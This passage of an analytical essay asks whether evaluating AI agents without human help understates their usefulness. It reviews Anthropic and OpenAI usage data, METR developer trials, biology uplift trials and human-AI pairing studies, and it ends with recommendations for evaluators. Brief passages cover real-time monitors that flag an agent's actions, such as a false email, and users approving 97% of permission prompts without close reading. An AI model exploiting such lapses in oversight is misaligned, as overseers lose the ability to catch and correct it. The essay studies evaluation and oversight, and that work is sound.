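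Better memory doesn't always lead to better judgment. The paper cites an Epoch AI experiment in which strong models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, kept notes on what they had learned from a complicated board game. After 30 attempts, they were no better at it.

The reasoning setting did matter. In the pilot runs, with reasoning switched off, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote papers too poor to send to the graders. With extra-high reasoning, the work improved but failed in the same ways. The team suspects that still more reasoning might help but that more time or money wouldn't, since the agents didn't use all they had. The original authors spent much longer on their papers and used far more computing, but the graders objected mainly to the agents' choice of experiments and data, not to the amount.

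The team couldn't test the strongest models of the time on the research itself because of Anthropic's limits on Fable 5. It planned follow-ups with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, and with better scaffolds. GPT-6 Astra came out after the study and scored much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with the same harness, so the findings may not hold for newer models.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that some team members' expectations could have affected both the design and the interpretation of their study. Members of the core team are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence any time soon. A sceptic has less reason than a company to keep improving a scaffold after a failure. The team tried to compensate with pilot runs, generous budgets and collaborators who disagreed with them. The core team blames the failures on a lack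 of creativity, while some of those collaborators blame faulty reasoning or agents getting locked into early beliefs. The graders had biases too, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. The team released reviews and logs for others to check, but held back the detailed logs for the paper that wasn't yet public.

### The run with a researcher in it

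No researcher steered the agent in any of these runs. In the main runs, the experts framed the questions, helped set the budgets, and then graded the results. Africa wrote in a progress report that each time the agent dropped an idea, the ideas that followed were more limited and duller. A supervisor who saw that happening would normally have said something, but the experiment tested whether the agent could manage without one.

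The study is therefore fairly good evidence about unaided research by the models and scaffolds it used. It doesn't show how much a researcher could achieve with the same agent, though parts of it suggest it might be quite a lot. Both graders were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. They also found a few minor results interesting, such as the finding that training a model on only the style of harmful answers didn't make it misbehave more widely. An agent that starts with sensible ideas and does all the engineering, but gives up on the ideas too soon, could be very useful to somebody who knows when to persist.

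Papailiopoulos's suggestion about bytes shows that such help can matter, at least when it comes from an expert. The graders had the expertise for these two questions, but perhaps knew too much to help fairly. They had already found their own answers and could hardly have avoided steering the agent toward them. A cleaner test would pair the agent with a researcher who knows the field but hasn't seen the paper, and have a similar researcher attempt the same question without the agent.

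## What do records of everyday use show?

Companies that sell AI models hold records of millions of sessions in which people work with the models. Nobody assigned the tasks or fixed the amount of help, so these records can't replace an experiment. But they cover far more people and kinds of work than any trial, and most come from people using production models to get something done.

### Nineteen hours against three and a half

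In the January edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared the Claude.ai chat service with the API (application programming interface). In chat, a person can read each reply and respond to it. Through the API, a customer's software sends the requests, often with nobody reading along. Claude succeeded half the time at API tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours, while in chat it succeeded half the time at tasks that would take a person about 19 hours.

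The two figures are much less comparable than they look, but at face value they suggest that the model can handle tasks more than five times as long when a person is in the conversation. Anthropic suggests that this is because a conversation breaks a complex task into smaller steps and the user can correct the course after each one, which is what the unfairness objection would predict.

Anthropic randomly sampled a million chat conversations and a million API records from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated from each transcript how long the task would take a person without AI and whether the attempt had succeeded. Nobody timed the tasks or asked the users whether they had got what they wanted. The researchers grouped the transcripts by type of work, using O\*NET, a US database of the tasks that make up each occupation. They plotted each type's success rate against its estimated length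 and fitted one straight line for chat and one for the API.

Success through the API fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks over five hours, so the API line crosses 50% within the range of the data. Success in chat fell so slowly that Anthropic had to extend the line beyond the data to find where it would cross. When a line falls that slowly, a small error in its height moves the crossing a long way. If success drops by one percentage point per hour of task length, a line drawn three points too high will cross 50% three hours too late.

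The 3.5-hour figure is also a bit odd, because API records had an overall success rate of 49% and an average task length of 1.7 hours, yet the fitted line puts success above 50% at that length. This is probably because each point on the chart is a type of work, so a very common type with poor results may count no more than a rare one with good results. If so, the 3.5-hour figure describes a typical type of task rather than a typical request.

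Claude was also grading its own work. Anthropic checked the estimates against a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts and calls them directionally accurate but not exact. AI judges can score work too highly, as the Center for AI Safety's did with the freelance projects. But that would probably raise both lines, so it may not explain much of the gap between them.

The amount of context the judge had probably matters more. It had the whole conversation for each chat but only one request and one reply for each API record, because Anthropic can't link a record to the ones before it. Some of these API records came from the middle of a longer exchange. If an agent fixed a bug on its eighth attempt, any of the first seven records would look like a failure, whereas a chat that took eight attempts would count as one success.

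The API records also include work done with human help. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Code had come to make up a large share of the sampled API traffic, in small calls that the analysis labels as separate tasks. People often steer Claude Code as it works. In the January edition, 32% of the chats were "directive", meaning the user handed over a task with minimal back-and-forth. So the comparison puts some assisted work in the automated group and a lot of nearly unassisted work in the chat group. Comparing directive chats with collaborative ones would at least keep the type of record the same.

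### Users choose the tasks

Even with perfect records, the gap wouldn't measure the effect of human help, because METR gives each model a fixed set of tasks and Claude's users choose their own. Anthropic points out that observed success therefore depends partly on users' judgment about what will work, and will overstate the model's ability if users avoid tasks they expect it to fail.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose people want 1,000 ten-hour tasks done, and human help makes no difference. The model completes 80% of the half that suit it well and 20% of the half that suit it badly.

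| Who chooses the tasks | Well-suited tasks | Badly suited tasks | Recorded success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the model gets all of them | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Users who recognise most of the bad ones | 500 | 100 | 70% |

The success rate in the users' records is 20 points higher than in a test on the full set of tasks, but the users' help contributed nothing to that difference. The rate is higher only because they didn't give the agent 400 unpromising tasks.

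Splitting a task up has a similar effect. If a user divides a ten-hour job into five two-hour conversations, each with a 90% chance of success, and gives up at the first failure, the log will show 90% success at two-hour tasks but not that 41% of the jobs were never finished. Retrying has the opposite effect. A user who makes up to three attempts at a task, each with a 50% chance of success, will get it done 87.5% of the time, but the log will show the model failing half its tasks.

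API customers also choose which tasks to give a model, and they tend to automate those it can do without much supervision. That would raise the API's success rate, so the effect of human help could in principle be larger than the gap between chat and the API suggests. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 52% of API use and 36% of chat. Within chat, Claude rated its success at 61% for software development and 78% for managing everyday life, so some of the gap may arise because API use involves more coding.

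In the March edition, people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 after further controls, such as for model and country. Anthropic thinks people may be learning to use the model better, which would support the idea that a practised user gets more out of it than a tester does. It also warns that people who got poor results may have left before six months, leaving the more successful users in the longer-term group. Even if practice explains the whole difference, an effect of about 4 points is small.

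### How often people step in

Chat records show little about agents, which may take dozens of actions between user messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures turns in Claude Code. A turn starts when the user sends a prompt and lasts until Claude stops working. The 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. The median hardly changed from about 45 seconds, according to the summary at jc-aiwiki.

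At the time, Claude Code asked for the user's approval before each action by default, but users could turn this off. According to Blockchain News, new users did so in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped checking every action and started watching for problems, which is roughly how the motivated user in the objection behaves.

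Besides interrupting the agent, users also help by redirecting it between turns. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from an average of 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models, better habits and a better product could each have contributed.

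Anthropic concluded from the study that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. As The Decoder describes it, the argument for this "deployment overhang" is that the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, and that METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But METR's figure is the time a person would need, and an agent might do several hours of human work in a 45-minute run. Anthropic acknowledges this difference in the study, which The Greek Courier (2026) reprinted, and presents its conclusion as a suggestion. If Anthropic is right, some of the help in these records was unnecessary, so we can't assume that agents needed every correction they got.

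Some of the help people gave was minimal. Anthropic later made a more autonomous setting the default on several plans, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably for harmless commands, but a person who approves nearly everything may not be reading closely. The announcement also says that business customers who use the new setting complete about 25% more code changes than those who don't. The setting may not have caused that difference, because the heaviest users may have been the first to switch.

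### People mostly supply the plan

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026 to study what people contribute as well as how often. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. It also separated planning decisions, such as what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change.

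On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led the agent to take around ten actions.

An agent that runs alone therefore lacks the person who would normally make most of the planning decisions and catch its mistakes. The agents in the study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues were weakest at the part of the work that users of coding agents usually do themselves, which makes the study a poor guide to ordinary assisted work. The missing help also looks substantial, since a user who makes 70% of the planning decisions has done a good part of the job.

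This doesn't show that agents can't plan. People may keep the planning because only they know what they want. How much they delegate also depends on the product. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Claude Code users chose stronger models more often, but they still delegated more when Anthropic compared sessions on the same model. Evidently people can get a blog post with very little steering, though nobody checked whether the posts were equally good.

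### Who is doing the helping

The coding study also offers evidence on whether users need skill as well as motivation. A model rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, so an accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce could count as an expert without knowing how to program. Because the researchers couldn't see what happened after a session, they used a strict measure called verified success. The transcript had to suggest that the user got what they wanted and contain at least one concrete sign of this, such as tests passing or the user saying so.

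| Sessions | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone but novices) |

"Trouble" means things like errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or an annoyed user. The researchers counted a troubled session as abandoned if it failed without producing a line of code. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems enough for most purposes. Ordinary tasks probably require less expertise than the one Papailiopoulos set, where his years on the problem mattered so much.

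The comparison is better than most because Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, from people in the same broad occupational group. It still can't rule out that experts bring clearer or easier problems. The expertise ratings are also somewhat circular, because they were based partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. A user whose session went badly may therefore have looked more like a novice. To separate the user's skill from whatever else comes with it, researchers would have to assign tasks and help at random, as in a controlled trial.

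Even verified success depends on people's habits. In sessions that produced code, managers had the highest verified success rate of any large occupation, slightly ahead of software engineers. Anthropic thinks experience managing people may help with managing agents, but also that managers may be more likely to tell Claude when it has done what they asked.

### Interventions at OpenAI

Researchers at AI companies are probably among the most motivated users of AI agents. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of model output a day at list prices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents succeeded at these researchers' tasks. An AI classifier grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person and judged the outcomes, excluding those it was uncertain about. Success rates generally rose between January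 and July. But over the previous six months, humans had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI takes this to mean that agents still need significant steering, especially on complex work. That is plausible, but the figure only shows that people intervened in the successful runs, not that the agents needed the help. For example, 60 of 100 tasks of this length might succeed, 35 of them with some human help. If all the help was essential, the agents would have completed 25 alone. If the researchers were merely impatient, or changed their minds about what they wanted, the agents might have completed all 60. The figure fits both cases, and researchers would need to rerun the same tasks without help to tell them apart.

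Comparing the success rates of runs with and without help wouldn't measure the effect of help, because people are more likely to step in when something has gone wrong. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs go smoothly, and 45 of those succeed without help. The other 50 run into difficulty and get help, which raises their chance of success from 10% to 30%. Runs with help would then succeed 30% of the time and runs without it 90%, so help would appear harmful even though it tripled the success rate of the runs that received it. This selection effect can make help look either worse or better than it is.

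Over the year, OpenAI's researchers delegated more of every kind of work to agents, including technical troubleshooting and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output. People still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, meaning it could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervised. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. These companies have the most to gain from removing human supervisors, although they may also keep them for safety, whether or not the agents need help.

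### The price of paying attention

The objection depends on the user noticing when the agent gets stuck. By August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so a researcher with an average load who did nothing but watch her agents could give each one about a third of her attention. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that human attention had become the bottleneck there too. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

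So people don't read it all, and they build tools to monitor the agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same study that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. At these companies, supervision seems to be taking more effort as people run more agents at once.

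A trial with no human help is therefore unrealistic, but so is one with a helper who watches every step. Many busy users probably check in now and then, as the team did once a day in the App Store trial.

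## Do motivated people get more out of the model in controlled trials?

Usage records can't show how much people add to an agent's work, because users choose both the tasks and when to step in. In a randomised trial, researchers assign access to a model at random, by person or by task. If the trial is large enough, a difference in results comes from access to the model and not from who chose to use it.

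Most of these trials measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it. Uplift can be large even when the model does better alone than people do with its help. To learn whether testing a model alone understates what it can do, researchers have to compare people using the model with the model working alone.

### Developers who were slower with AI

Programmers who know their software well and want a task finished are close to the motivated users in the objection. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 such programmers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They supplied 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they were free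 to choose any tool or none. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed they had saved 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast savings of nearly 40%. So a user's report that a model works well with a bit of steering is weak evidence, even if the user is an expert who has just spent weeks steering it.

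Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they already knew their projects very well. The projects were large, averaging more than a million lines of code, and many of the requirements for a good solution were unwritten. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code.

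In METR's study of similar problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nothing ready to use when it worked alone. The developers in the trial did finish nearly all their tasks to their projects' standards. They made up for what the model lacked, but on average they would have finished faster by writing the code themselves. The objection assumes that the model needs only a little help, but here that help seems to have taken more time than the model saved.

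The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the rest, and the developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. They may still have been slowed down because they weren't good at using AI, since with 16 people, comparisons between subgroups can't show much either way. Becker and colleagues also couldn't settle whether poor elicitation contributed. The developers had the models generate fairly little text, and more computing or better prompts might have made the output more reliable.

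Newer models probably changed the result, though it is hard to say by how much. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The 95% intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so AI may have had no effect in either group.

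METR considers even these figures unreliable, partly because developers were reluctant to work without AI. More of them now refused to do half their work without it, though METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

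The missing people and tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true saving is likely larger than its estimate. It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks that developers can't pick themselves, and trials in which each developer uses AI on every task or on none. It is also using surveys, but in its May survey, METR (2026) warns that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions, as the developers in the original trial had shown.

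### Novices on a screen and in a laboratory

Neither of METR's trials included an agent working alone on the same tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They worked on hard questions and computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while others had only the internet.

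Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, which appears to be a ratio of odds rather than of percentages. By either measure the uplift was large. Yet the models often did better alone than with the novices:

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | 49% |
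| LAB-Bench (biology research questions) | 42% | 61% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 41% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 28% | 21% for the best model |

On the first two tests, testing the models alone would have overstated what these users could get from them. On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices did better than any single model, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that back-and-forth exchanges with the model help more on open-ended questions. That would support the objection, since open-world tasks are highly open-ended. However, a few participants found questions from this exam posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

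About 83% of the novices tried to verify what the models told them, and roughly half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers, so they weren't simply lazy or credulous. In this setting, people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. But it isn't clear how motivated the novices were. Most of those doing the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for good answers. Beating the best model was also a demanding standard, because a participant using several models couldn't know in advance which would score best.

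Effects found in on-screen tasks may not carry over to physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. The participants then had eight weeks in a biology laboratory without guidance. Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five with only the internet (6.6%). With so few completions, we can learn very little from the trial about the size of any difference in completion. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without.

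People with models made somewhat better progress along the way. They had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of them completed the step. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which covers anything from a modest harm to a substantial benefit.

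A model can't do physical laboratory work alone, so this trial can't compare people using a model with a model working by itself. It is still relevant to the assumption that willing people will find a way to use the information a model can provide. These participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, had four hours of training in using models, and sent them 23 prompts a day. The researchers had the models' safety classifiers switched off. Even so, people in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with models lost some confidence in them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

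A better model might have made fewer factual errors, which were a serious problem in one of the tasks, but it would be less likely to replace watching someone do the work. Results seem to depend on the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier trials on biological and related risks. A 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts found no significant uplift, while a later trial found uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. The trials differed in design, so the models may not account for the whole change.

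### When the pair beats both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, before the current agents existed. Differences were measured with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

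On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the analysis shows the split especially well, because the AI was equally accurate on both tasks:

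| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, someone who can't tell fake reviews from real ones also can't tell when the AI has misclassified a review.

A bit of algebra shows how this works. Suppose a model is right with probability m, and a person reviews its answers, correcting a share c of the wrong ones and spoiling a share f of the right ones. Together they are right with probability m(1 − f) + (1 − m)c. The person improves on the model only if (1 − m)c is greater than mf. Take somebody who corrects 60% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones:

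| Model alone | Model with this person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 75% |
| 73% | 82% |
| 95% | 88.5% |

The person is equally skilled in every row, but makes the results worse once the model is right more than about 86% of the time. The earlier fifty-step example didn't show this because its helpers never broke anything that was working. As models improve, users have to become more selective about overruling them, and an ordinary user will make things worse on more tasks.

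For now, professionals probably still do better than agents on many open-world tasks. Agents fail at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, all of which a professional had completed. If the older pattern holds, a professional working with an agent should comfortably beat the agent alone on such projects, but a person who couldn't have done the project alone might not. The evidence for this is indirect, though, since about 85% of the effects in the 2024 analysis came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. On tasks where people created something, the person and the AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.19), but this could easily have been chance.

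The overall pattern also holds for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative models. People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but the pair did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Results were better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which is roughly what happens when a programmer plans and an agent writes the code. This is only an association, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

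AI agents did most of the work for the new analysis, from finding papers to extracting numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. Only 54 of the experiments it covers tested the AI alone. The analysis also excludes studies that haven't yet been peer-reviewed, so many of the models in it are probably well behind current ones.

Medical studies show both outcomes. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalyses two studies in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI. In all six settings, covering 8,723 judgments, the clinicians did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. In *HeartAgent* (2026), two cardiologists working together included the right diagnosis in their top three in 65% of 100 cases, compared with about 60% for the agent. The agent's help raised their score by another 12 percentage points. Two doctors are a very small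 sample and the agent ran on an older model, but the result fits the rule that a person and an AI together outperform either alone when the person is better than the AI to begin with.

### What "motivated" leaves out

The trials suggest that wanting the task done, as the user in the objection does, is only a small part of what makes a user effective. The user also needs to put in effort, know something about the subject, know how to work with a model, and notice when the model is wrong.

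Motivation most obviously supplies effort, but there is little evidence that effort helps on its own. In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more were not measurably more successful at the one task where the researchers could check. Papailiopoulos's messages telling Codex to keep trying didn't get it to finish either. A lack of effort may still do harm. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a small web game with GPT-4.1, either as an agent that edited their code or as a chatbot that gave them only short generic examples. Students with the agent who pasted in the instructions as prompts and accepted every edit tended to understand their code less well.

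Knowledge of the subject matters more as tasks get harder. In the web game, weaker programmers with the agent did as well as stronger ones, presumably because the agent could do nearly everything. Office work with many interrelated files is harder, and *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) reports that 20 domain experts who could use agents clearly beat fully autonomous agents on it at every level of difficulty. This directly supports the objection, but the experts did not also work without agents, so we can't tell how much of the result was their own work.

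The *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), on a data science competition, gives a better idea of what experts contribute. In the medical challenges, several participants compared patients' vital signs with clinically normal ranges, which an agent looking only for patterns in the data had no particular reason to do. Some teams started with fully autonomous systems and gave up on them when further prompting helped less and less. Others devised an approach themselves and had the agent carry it out. These are the participants' own accounts, but they are consistent with Anthropic's records, in which users who knew the subject succeeded more often than novices.

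*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) statistically separates people's ability to do a task alone from their ability to do it with AI, using data on 667 people. GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, by 23. People who were better at working out what others know and think got more from the AI, but did no better alone. A user with this skill may notice sooner what the model has misinterpreted or what information it lacks.

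According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), people in the same study also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve, so their gains didn't come only from copying correct answers. This gives the objection some support, because a model that fails at a problem alone may still help a person with it. But these were short exchanges with 2024 models on benchmark questions, not weeks of supervising an agent.

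Noticing errors may be the hardest part, and using an agent can make it harder. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the students who used the agent finished the game faster and more accurately than those who used the chatbot. But they then scored much lower on questions about their own code, even though the agent had summarised its changes and let them review each edit. Their advantage mostly disappeared when they had to extend the game without the agent. A user who doesn't understand the work so far is less able to help an agent that gets stuck later.

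People can learn to spot errors if they find out which answers were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses earlier experiments and tentatively finds that human–AI pairs did better when people received feedback on the outcomes. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when people had this feedback and worse results when they didn't. Since many experiments give no feedback, they may underestimate what practised users can achieve with AI. But users get little practice when feedback comes late, as it does for a shopkeeper who learns only at the end of the month that the prices were wrong.

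### The best users

A defender of the objection can accept all this and reply that it was never about average users. Trials full of novices or reluctant students provide little evidence about the few people who may be exceptionally good at working with agents. METR's second trial suggests that the keenest users are also the most likely to stay away. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to allow for this by giving extra weight to the developers and tasks with the largest gains, and estimates a speedup of about 20% on assumptions that deliberately lean high. The true speedup could still be higher, because reweighting can't recover data on people who never took part.

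The reply is right about what is possible, since one well-documented success, such as Papailiopoulos's transformer, is enough to establish that. But we can't tell from one success how many other people could do the same, or how often Papailiopoulos would succeed on other problems.

Researchers would also have to identify the best users on one set of tasks and test them on another, because the top performers in a single trial may just have been lucky. Suppose 50 equally skilled users each attempt 20 tasks, with a 50% chance of success on each. There is about a 65% chance that at least one of them will complete 15 or more and look like an expert at working with AI. People who share their successes with agents online are selected in a similar way, but nobody knows how many others tried.

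No published randomised trial seems to compare proven expert users working with a current agent on a long, open-ended task with the same agent working alone. Such a trial would need several experts per task and a record of how much time they spent watching and correcting the agent.

This trial would avoid one problem METR has in measuring uplift, which is that many enthusiastic users now refuse to do some of their work without AI. Everyone in this trial could keep using AI, because the unfairness objection is about the difference between an agent with a skilled user and the same agent without one.

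## How should evaluators run and report such trials?

Evaluators can make unaided results harder to misread without waiting for a trial with expert helpers. Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations, which they call preliminary, for open-world evaluations. They found that almost every published example lacked at least one of four things: a clear statement of what it was meant to measure, a record of human interventions, public logs, or cost figures alongside the result.

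### The six recommendations

Evaluators should begin by saying which ability they are measuring and what would follow from a success. Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed so sharply about Carlini's C compiler partly because he hadn't done this. The same happened when Wilson Lin of the code-editor company Cursor had hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents build a web browser in a week. Some people found that the compiler couldn't compile "hello world", usually the first program a beginner writes, without extra work. The browser ran to more than a million lines and could display simple websites, but users complained that its welcome page hung. Both projects were impressive evidence that agents can work productively for days on a well-defined task, but much less impressive as software for people to use.

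If evaluators say that they are testing how well an agent works alone, readers can't reasonably take the result as a measure of what people can achieve with it. This answers the part of the unfairness objection that is about misleading readers, but only for those who read past the headline. It also doesn't tell them whether human help would have changed the result.

Evaluators should also let people help with incidental obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs and crashed programs, and record when and how they did so. The unfairness objection is strongest for these obstacles. This doesn't cover an agent that needed advice about the work itself. People will also disagree about which obstacles are incidental, so the record should include the evaluators' reasons for helping, which few published trials give.

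Evaluators should then analyse the agent's logs and publish them. Readers who suspect that a small correction would have saved the run can look for the point where it went wrong and judge how much help the agent needed, though they can't know how it would have responded. Anyone analysing the logs could still miss something, because a long run can produce hundreds of millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. To help with this problem, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has released Transect. The institute describes it as an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

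Reading logs afterwards can't stop an agent from sending a false email, so Kapoor and colleagues also recommend monitoring in real time, for example with a second agent that flags problems as they occur. This mainly protects other people, but who receives the warnings also affects the fairness of the trial. If the warnings go to a person who corrects the agent, the correction is an intervention, and if they go straight to the agent, the monitor is part of the scaffold. Evaluators should report which they chose, because an agent with a good monitor isn't working under the same conditions as one without.

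Dry runs address the complaint that the testers' equipment was faulty, at least for the parts of the task they cover. In the iPhone app trial, the testers stopped both dry runs before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. The dry runs therefore couldn't reveal problems that arose during the ten-day wait for approval, such as the agent losing track of its credentials.

The last recommendation is to report cost. Agents do better on many tasks when they have more to spend, so a failure on a budget of $1,000 may be weak evidence of what would happen with $10,000. When evaluators can afford several runs, Kapoor and colleagues suggest reporting the success rate per dollar, or how often at least one of many attempts succeeds. Readers can then see whether the budget was too small. Human attention is easier to overlook than spending on the model because it doesn't appear on the bill.

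Evaluators could follow all six recommendations without settling the main dispute, because none requires a run in which somebody helps with the substance of the work.

### A scale of help

To find out how much help matters, evaluators have to vary it, and "with help" covers everything from restarting a program to doing half the job. A report could use six levels, each of which also allows the kinds of help above it:

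| Level of help | What the helper may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing after the start | Leaving the agent stuck at a CAPTCHA |
| Incidental obstacles only | Remove barriers unrelated to the ability under test | Restarting a crashed program |
| Reminders to continue | Tell the agent to keep working or reread its instructions | Pointing out that half the time is left |
| General feedback | Point out faults that any user could see | Asking for clearer writing |
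| Expert direction | Supply ideas or corrections that require knowledge of the task | Suggesting that a neural network work with bytes |
| Taking over steps | Do part of the work | Adding an article's footnotes by hand |

A higher level means that more of the substance came from the helper, not that the help took longer. An expert may need ten seconds to suggest bytes, while someone who is only allowed to restart programs may have to watch the screen all day. A report therefore needs to give the helper's time separately, including time spent watching.

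Suppose an agent has to set up an online shop and make ten sales within a week, and the evaluators run the trial ten times at each level. They could report the results like this:

| Level of help | Successful runs | Human minutes per run | Helper's expertise | Money spent per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 0 | No helper | $120 |
| Incidental obstacles only | 4 of 10 | 15 | None needed | $130 |
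| Reminders to continue | 4 of 10 | 20 | None needed | $170 |
| General feedback | 5 of 10 | 60 | Ordinary online shopper | $180 |
| Expert direction | 8 of 10 | 90 | Experienced online seller | $190 |
| Taking over steps | 9 of 10 | 240 | Experienced online seller | $150 |
| Person without the agent | 9 of 10 | 600 | Experienced online seller | $40 |

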